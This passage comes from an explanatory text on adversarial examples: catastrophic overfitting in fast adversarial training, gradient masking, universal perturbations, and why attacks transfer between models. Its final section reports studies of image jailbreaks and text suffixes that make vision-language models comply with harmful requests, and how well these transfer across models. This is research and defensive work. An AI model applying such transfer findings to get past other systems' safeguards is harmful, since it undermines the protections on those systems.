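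They followed a ResNet-18 as they trained it with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. For the first 20 or so passes through the data, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so one gradient was nearly as good as many. Then, at about the 23rd pass, three things changed together:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
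| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

FGSM training lowers the loss at only one perturbed point per image. Weights that turn the gradient towards a harmless point lower this loss just as well as weights that make the network robust. The gradient of the two-input function used earlier to show how FGSM can fail also points towards a harmless point.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a mechanism in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. During the collapse, one filter became a kind of edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel noise. Its output on clean images was mostly negative, so most of its ReLU units were off, but slight noise switched nearly half of them on. If the filter had 1,000 units with equal output weights, with 10 on for the clean image and 500 on for the noisy one, the cosine between the gradients at the two images would be only 10/√(10 × 500), or 0.14, even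 if the original 10 stayed on. Setting this filter to zero raised the trained network's gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find a single filter responsible in deep networks.

Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought that it exposes the network to perturbations throughout the budget, whereas plain FGSM changes nearly every value by the full ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD perturbations with every change pushed out to +ε or −ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training, so varying the size of the changes wasn't necessary. In their view, the random start helps because it makes the average perturbation shorter, and the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. Plain FGSM with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 did about as well as FGSM with a random start (45.4%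 and 45.6%, both with early stopping).

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead argues that a random start helps the network recover, because it can still produce useful attacks after a collapse begins. In the paper's experiments, a network trained with plain FGSM kept regaining its robustness if each collapse was followed by a few batches of PGD training.

Random starts delay the problem but don't solve it. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that random starts delayed the collapse from the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, random starts stopped working once the budget reached 10/255. Even two-step PGD training collapsed at larger budgets.

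Preventing the gradient from turning also prevents the collapse, which is the best evidence that the turning causes it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty for low gradient alignment to FGSM training, and the networks stayed robust at every budget they tried, up to 32/255. The penalty made training about three times slower, which cancels much of the time saved by using one step. This result also doesn't explain why the gradient starts to turn, and *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describes the mechanism as still poorly explained.

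The gradient is thus a reliable guide in some networks and useless in others. Before training, the ResNet-18 had a gradient alignment of 0.85, consistent with proofs that random networks have stable gradients. Training that relies on this stability can destroy it, but the network still makes errors within the perturbation budget, and an attacker who takes more steps finds them.

### Gradient masking

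A network that has gone through catastrophic overfitting looks robust when tested only with FGSM. Researchers call this gradient masking. The decision boundary is still close to the images, but an attacker can no longer find it by following the gradient.

Tramèr and colleagues checked how far adversarial training had moved the boundary of an MNIST network. They took attack directions from an ordinary network, whose boundary was 1.64 away on average. Along those directions, the adversarially trained network's boundary was an average of 0.63 from the ordinary network's, compared with 0.32 for another ordinary network. A perturbation of length 2.3, less than half the budget of 5, would therefore typically cross both boundaries. They concluded that the training had mainly damaged the gradients that a direct attack uses.

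For years, masked gradients and weak attacks made defences look more robust in evaluations than they were. Wong and colleagues list several defences that stronger attacks later defeated, including defensive distillation and logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar logits to pairs of images. In 2018, two groups began to defeat published defences in large numbers.

Exact verification avoids the problem by proving that no perturbation within the budget changes the label, but it is practical only for small networks. Wong and colleagues used it on MNIST at ε = 0.1, because verification at the training budget of 0.3 would have taken too long. A network trained with one-step attacks from random starts had a robust accuracy of 97.5% against PGD and a verified accuracy of 96.8%. For a network trained with PGD, the figures were 97.7% and 96.7%. PGD therefore overestimated robustness by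 at most one percentage point, and both kinds of training produced real robustness at ε = 0.1.

### How robust the best networks are

On CIFAR-10, the most robust networks keep a little over 70% accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026) gives scores for several networks in the RobustBench ranking. An ordinary network with 94.8% clean accuracy falls to 0% under the attack. The one-step network from Wong and colleagues reaches 43.2%, another network from 2020 reaches 60.0%, and one from 2023 reaches 71.1%.

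The same study attributes the remaining errors to the high dimension of each class's region, based on the correlational evidence discussed earlier. Overfitting is a better-established limit. Rice, Wong and Kolter drew attention in 2020 to the gradual decline in robust accuracy on new images as adversarial training continues. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw a slight decline of this kind even with their alignment penalty, which suggests that the gradual decline is separate from the sudden collapse.

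An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with ℓ2 lengths of up to 1.7, which may be enough to make an image's true class unclear. Among the perturbed images for the adversarially trained network of Paiton and colleagues, a ship altered by an ℓ2 length of 1.12 could pass for a car at first glance, though a horse altered by 1.2 was still clearly a horse. Some of the errors counted against the most robust networks may therefore be on images whose true class is no longer clear.

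## Why does one perturbation work on other inputs and other models?

A single faint pattern can change the label a network gives to most photographs, and perturbations computed on one network often fool another that the attacker has never seen. We should expect both if a perturbation's direction matters more than the input's position, since a perturbation that fools a network on one image should then work on others, and networks with similar decision boundaries should share adversarial examples.

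### One perturbation for most images

A single perturbation can't fool a two-class linear classifier on every input, which is why the 3s and 7s needed opposite perturbations. But when there are 1,000 equally common classes, a perturbation that raises one class's logit far enough changes the label of 99.9% of images.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that deep networks have small perturbations of this kind. Their algorithm builds one from a set of training images:

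1. Start with v = 0.
2. Add v to the next image. If this already changes the label, go on to the following image.
3. If not, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that takes the perturbed image across the boundary, and add that change to v.
4. If v now exceeds the budget, project it back, as in PGD.
5. Keep going through the set until v changes the labels of the desired share of images.

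The algorithm needs several passes because a change made for one image can undo the perturbation's effect on another. PGD can also produce universal perturbations. The version in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) replaces the loss on one image with the average loss over many. Each step then follows the sign of the average gradient, where components that differ between images tend to cancel.

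Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed one perturbation for each network from 10,000 ImageNet training images, with an ℓ∞ norm of at most 10/255. They then added each perturbation to 50,000 validation images that the algorithm had not used.

| Network | Share of validation images that changed label |
|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% |
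| VGG-19 | 77.8% |

The rates on the 10,000 training images were almost the same. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation built from only 500 images, half as many as there are classes, fooled the network on more than 30% of validation images.

GoogLeNet gave most of the perturbed images one of a few dominant labels, as we would expect from the linear example with many classes. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations are Not Bugs, They are Features* (2020) found that the logits for a perturbed image correlated strongly with the logits for the perturbation alone, and only weakly with the logits for the clean image. The network therefore responds mainly to the perturbation, even though a person looking at the same image mainly sees the original picture.

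A network has many universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed five for GoogLeNet, each from a different shuffling of the training images, and the cosine between any two was at most 0.1. This variety makes the network's vulnerability hard to remove by training. After VGG-F was trained further on images perturbed with ten such patterns, the fooling rate of a newly computed pattern fell from 93.7% to 76.2%, but a second round of training brought no further improvement.

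### Directions that images share

On CaffeNet, a universal perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 2,000, about 4% of the length of an average image, changed 85% of labels, while a random vector of the same length changed 10%. If the boundary near one image had no relation to the boundary near another, even the best universal perturbation would do little better than a random one. For most images, a random perturbation needs a length of about 20,000 to change the label.

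To see what the images have in common, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the shortest perturbation that changes each one's label. This perturbation meets the decision boundary at a right angle, so its direction is called the boundary normal. They collected the normals in a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how strongly the normals concentrate along each of a set of perpendicular axes. In a linear classifier with two classes, all the normals are parallel, so only one singular value is nonzero. CaffeNet's singular values fell much faster than those of random directions, so most of its normals lie close to a subspace of few dimensions. A random vector of length 2,000 in the subspace spanned by the 100 axes with the largest singular values changed the labels of 38% of new images.

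A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If a random perturbation needs a length of 20,000 to cross the nearest boundary, the margin (the distance to that boundary) is about 20,000/388, or 50. A random vector of length 2,000 in a 100-dimensional subspace typically moves an image 2,000/√100 = 200 along any one normal in that subspace, compared with 5 for a random vector in the full space. Half the time, it moves the image away from the boundary. If the boundaries were flat and every normal lay in the subspace, the vector would cross the nearest boundary for about 40% of images. The close match is partly luck, because margins vary and the normals lie only partly in the subspace.

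Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, proved lower bounds on the share of inputs that an attacker can fool using perturbations from a given subspace. The bounds depend on the inputs' margins and on how well the subspace aligns with the model's gradients.

Shared curvature can also help one perturbation work on many images. Moving an image parallel to a flat boundary never takes it across, but moving it sideways can if the boundary bends towards the image. If the boundary is 1 away and bends inwards with a radius of curvature of 50, moving about 10 sideways is enough, because 10²/(2 × 50) = 1. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) found directions in which the boundaries near many images bend inwards. Universal perturbations lay in strongly curved directions, although the algorithm that produced them does not use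 curvature.

Between one fixed pattern and a separate search for every image, there is a compromise. Patracone, Anquetil and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Modeling of the Adversarial Noise Space*, write each perturbation as

δ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_M d_M

where the attacker learns the directions d once from many images and chooses only the M coefficients for each new image. They report that these perturbations fool the original network with high probability and also transfer well, whereas perturbations made separately for each image usually transfer poorly. *Compositional Targeted Multi Label Universal Perturbations* (2025) applies a similar idea to models that give an image several labels at once. It learns attack vectors for each label and combines them. With 20 labels there are over a million possible sets of targets, but the attacker has to learn vectors for only 20 labels.

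Liu and Canu (2025), in *The data-driven transferable adversarial space*, learned such directions on one network and found that they also worked on others. They conclude that adversarial examples come from the distribution of the data. *Data-Free Universal Attack* (2025) attributes them to flaws in the models, arguing that simple patterns and even random noise can fool networks without any training images. This argument is weak because random noise has to be far larger than a universal perturbation to fool a network, and an attacker who uses only a network's weights still benefits from what the network learned from data.

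### Transfer between models

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples for one MNIST network often fooled others, including networks that had a different architecture or were trained on different images. Universal perturbations also transfer between networks. Those in the table above changed 39% to 74% of labels on the other five networks.

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested transfer between five ImageNet networks, using 100 images that all five classified correctly. The perturbations typically changed each pixel value by about 23 on the 0–255 scale, much more than the usual limits allow. Untargeted perturbations computed on one network reduced another's accuracy to between 5% and 39%. Targeted perturbations produced the chosen label on another network at most 4% of the time.

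An untargeted attack can still work on a second network when the perturbation has a much weaker effect there. Suppose the second network's logit for the correct class is 2 above the next-highest logit and 10 above the logit for the attacker's target. The transferred perturbation lowers the correct logit by 3, raises the target's by 3, and leaves the runner-up's unchanged. The runner-up's logit is now 1 above the correct class's, so the label is wrong, but the target's is still 4 below the correct class's. The second network can also choose a different wrong class from the first.

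Plots by Liu and colleagues show the same difference. They moved one image along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction, and recorded the label each network gave at every point in the resulting plane. Near the image, the boundaries around the correct class almost coincided, and the first wrong label along the gradient was "orange" for all three ResNets. Further away, the networks disagreed. Each network gave at most 21 of the 1,000 labels across the whole plane, so most target labels could not be reached within it.

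Liu and colleagues also found that the gradients of different networks were almost perpendicular, which they took as evidence against Goodfellow's explanation that perturbations transfer because they align with similar weights. But a slight alignment can be enough for transfer. A typical change of 23 per value gives the perturbation a total length of about 8,900. If the cosine between two networks' gradients is 0.05, following one gradient for this distance moves the image 450 along the other, nine times a margin of 50. Random noise of the same length would typically move it only 23. With a typical change of 2 per value, following the gradient would move the image only 39, less than the margin. Liu and colleagues found that perturbations this small transferred poorly.

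### Attacking several models at once

Attacking several models together strengthens the part of a perturbation that works on all of them. Liu and colleagues averaged the probabilities from four of their five networks, computed perturbations against the average, and tested them on the fifth. Depending on which network they left out, between 11% and 46% of targeted perturbations produced the chosen label, though these perturbations were about a third larger than those computed on a single network. Untargeted perturbations reduced the fifth network's accuracy to 6% or less, even though they were smaller than their single-network counterparts.

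They also tried the targeted perturbations on Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data they didn't know. Perturbations built using VGG-16 alone led to irrelevant labels for 57% of the images, and using four networks raised this to 76%. The share of labels close to the target rose from 2% to 18%.

The benefit of averaging follows from the angles between the gradients. Suppose all the gradients have the same length and any two have a cosine of ρ. The average of K gradients then has a cosine with the gradient of a new network of

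ρ√K / √(1 + (K − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.05, averaging four gradients raises the cosine from 0.05 to 0.09, so a perturbation of the same length has nearly twice the effect on the new network. As the number of networks grows, the cosine approaches √ρ, or about 0.22. The cosine rises because averaging partly cancels the parts specific to each network and keeps the part they share.

Averaging helps less when the networks are already similar. If ρ is 0.8, averaging over four networks raises the cosine only to 0.87. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) computed universal perturbations on one, three, five or seven ResNet-18s that differed only in their random seeds. The number of networks made no clear difference to transfer, which may be because the networks were already so similar.

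Defences tested only against direct attacks may fail against transferred ones. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) averaged the logits of four ordinary ImageNet networks. Its best attack used no information about the defences, yet fooled eight defended models 82% of the time on average.

### What the models have in common

For a perturbation to transfer between networks with different starting weights, training must make something about those networks similar. High-dimensional geometry can explain why two networks both have errors near every image, but not why they have the same errors. Random weights don't explain this either, because two untrained networks have unrelated gradients. Melamed and colleagues describe a mechanism in which weights along directions the training data doesn't use keep their random starting values. One perturbation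 then works on every input, though its sign may need to be flipped. But that perturbation depends on the starting weights, so it shouldn't transfer to a network with different ones.

| Explanation | What the models share | When transfer should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Similar linear weights | An approximately linear rule learned from the data | When one model is strongly nonlinear |
| The same predictive patterns | Patterns that help predict the label | When the models use different patterns, or the perturbation avoids the shared ones |
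| Similar interference | Overlaps between features | When the models arrange the same features differently |

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples transfer because different networks learn similar linear weights. In their view, networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, and this classifier has nearly the same weights whichever part of the data it learns from. They tested this by running FGSM examples made for a maxout network through a linear softmax classifier and an RBF network. On the images that the maxout network got wrong, the softmax classifier gave the same wrong digit 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%. Much of this gap arose because the RBF network made fewer errors. On images that both it and the maxout network got wrong, the softmax classifier gave the same digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. The corresponding figure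 for the RBF network was 54.3%.

The baseline for agreement should be higher than the 11% expected from guessing among nine wrong digits, because almost any classifier is more likely to mistake a 4 for a 9 than for a 0. The RBF network also agreed with the softmax classifier 53.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that the RBF network behaves linearly, but resemblance between the digits could explain it equally well. The gap of 30 percentage points between the softmax and RBF results is better evidence for their explanation, though they acknowledge that their explanation doesn't account for every shared mistake.

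The second explanation is that models share adversarial examples because they learn the same patterns, including non-robust ones. Jetley and Lord (2018) found that networks classify inputs using the same directions in which they are most vulnerable. Nakkiran's perturbations failed to transfer, which also fits this explanation because the attack avoided patterns that other networks had learned.

This explanation is compatible with the one based on similar linear weights, because useful patterns in the data can make the weights similar. For example, the perturbations in the theorems of Vardi, Frei and their colleagues are sums of training inputs or cluster centres. They depend on the data rather than the random starting weights, so they should transfer between networks trained on the same data.

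### When the arrangement of features converges

Stevinson and colleagues tested the third explanation, similar interference, in their small networks. They trained networks with seven classes and a two-dimensional bottleneck on three kinds of artificial data. For each kind, they measured how well attacks transferred from one network to the other in 45 pairs with different random seeds.

| Evidence in the training data | Arrangement of features across networks | Transfer |
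|---|---|---|
| Varies independently for each class | Varies widely | 5% |
| Appears together for pairs of classes | Partly fixed | 33% |
| Tends to appear together for neighbours in a circle of classes | Nearly identical, apart from rotation | 98% |

Features that often occur together interfere more often, so the networks learn arrangements that limit the harm. Stronger correlations between features leave fewer good arrangements. Rotating the whole arrangement doesn't change the overlaps between features, so the best input perturbation stays the same.

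In these linear networks, the interference explanation and the linear one partly coincide. Multiplying the two layers' weights gives a single linear classifier whose weights are the overlaps between features. The interference explanation adds a reason why those weights are similar or different across networks. The 5% result shows that networks trained on the same task with the same kind of data don't always learn similar weights. When the bottleneck allows many equally good arrangements, the random seed determines which one a network learns.

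The experiment changed the data as well as the arrangement, so the correlations in the data might have affected transfer in other ways. Stevinson and colleagues also measured transfer only in these artificial networks. In their CIFAR-10 vision transformers, the pattern of overlaps between classes was similar across random seeds, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99. This similarity would favour transfer, but it doesn't show that the overlaps cause it.

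### Recent measurements

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that the most important factor in transfer between these detectors, which distinguish real images from fake ones, depends on the attack. For AutoAttack, a shared backbone, the main network on which a detector is built, mattered more. For a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, shared pretraining and training data mattered more. Shared data can lead different architectures to learn the same patterns, while a shared backbone can give detectors similar decision boundaries even after different training. The study didn't measure gradients or representations, so it can't separate these causes.

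*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used only public images and CLIP, a general-purpose model, to compute universal, targeted perturbations. These fooled other models even though the attack had no access to their weights or training data. This is further evidence that models learn shared patterns. CLIP probably learns many of the patterns that specialised classifiers use.

The patterns can also be robust. According to *Defense That Attacks* (2025), perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks transfer better than those computed on ordinary ones. Maps of which pixels affected the output showed that the adversarially trained networks relied more on whole objects, which other models also have to recognise. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen a similar imbalance on MNIST, where perturbations from an adversarially trained network gave an ordinary network an error rate of 40.9%,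 while perturbations from the ordinary network gave the adversarially trained one an error rate of 19.6%.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared which parts of an image different classifiers were sensitive to. The similarity was near zero if either classifier was ordinary, but consistently positive between robust classifiers, even those with different architectures. Transfer followed the same pattern. Between robust classifiers, plain PGD did about as well as the strongest attack designed for transfer. Both studies find that robust networks share weaknesses, but they disagree about how well perturbations transfer from robust networks to ordinary ones.

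Perturbations that transfer between robust models don't necessarily transfer between images. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) found that an ordinary MNIST network's FGSM perturbations lay mostly in a small subspace, while those of an adversarially trained network did not. A robust network's perturbations may depend more on the object in the image, which varies between images but is the same for every network.

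Vision-language models answer questions about images. An image jailbreak is a perturbed image that makes such a model comply with harmful requests. Two studies from 2024 found that these jailbreaks don't seem to transfer between models. Gupta and colleagues explain this with two networks that compute the same function through different internal representations. Any change to the input affects both networks equally. But if a change to the internal representation is the best one for the first network, its effect on the second is scaled by the cosine of the angle between the two networks' best directions. If the representations have hundreds of dimensions and differ by a random rotation, this cosine is usually close to zero and is as likely to be negative as positive.

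The ResNet-18s behaved as this predicts. Perturbations of the input images transferred well, while those applied to hidden layers mostly failed to transfer, with some success only in the first layer. Gupta and colleagues also attacked 16 vision-language models using text alone. They computed suffixes on two models at a time, and success rates on the other 14 ranged from 0% to 100%. Transfer was often stronger between models built on the same language model, but sharing an image encoder made little difference. These results show that the models can share weaknesses, although the suffixes are not small perturbations.

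Gupta and colleagues suggest that an image acts on a vision-language model like a change to its internal representation, because an adapter converts the image into the language model's internal values. This is only an analogy, since the image is still an input. By their theorem, an image jailbreak would transfer perfectly between two models that responded to images in the same way, so if it fails to transfer, the models must respond differently. Image jailbreaks did transfer between models whose adapters produced closely aligned representations. This resembles the result in Stevinson's small networks, where transfer increased as the arrangements of features became more similar. However, Gupta and colleagues compared whole representations and didn't test whether overlapping features caused the transfer.
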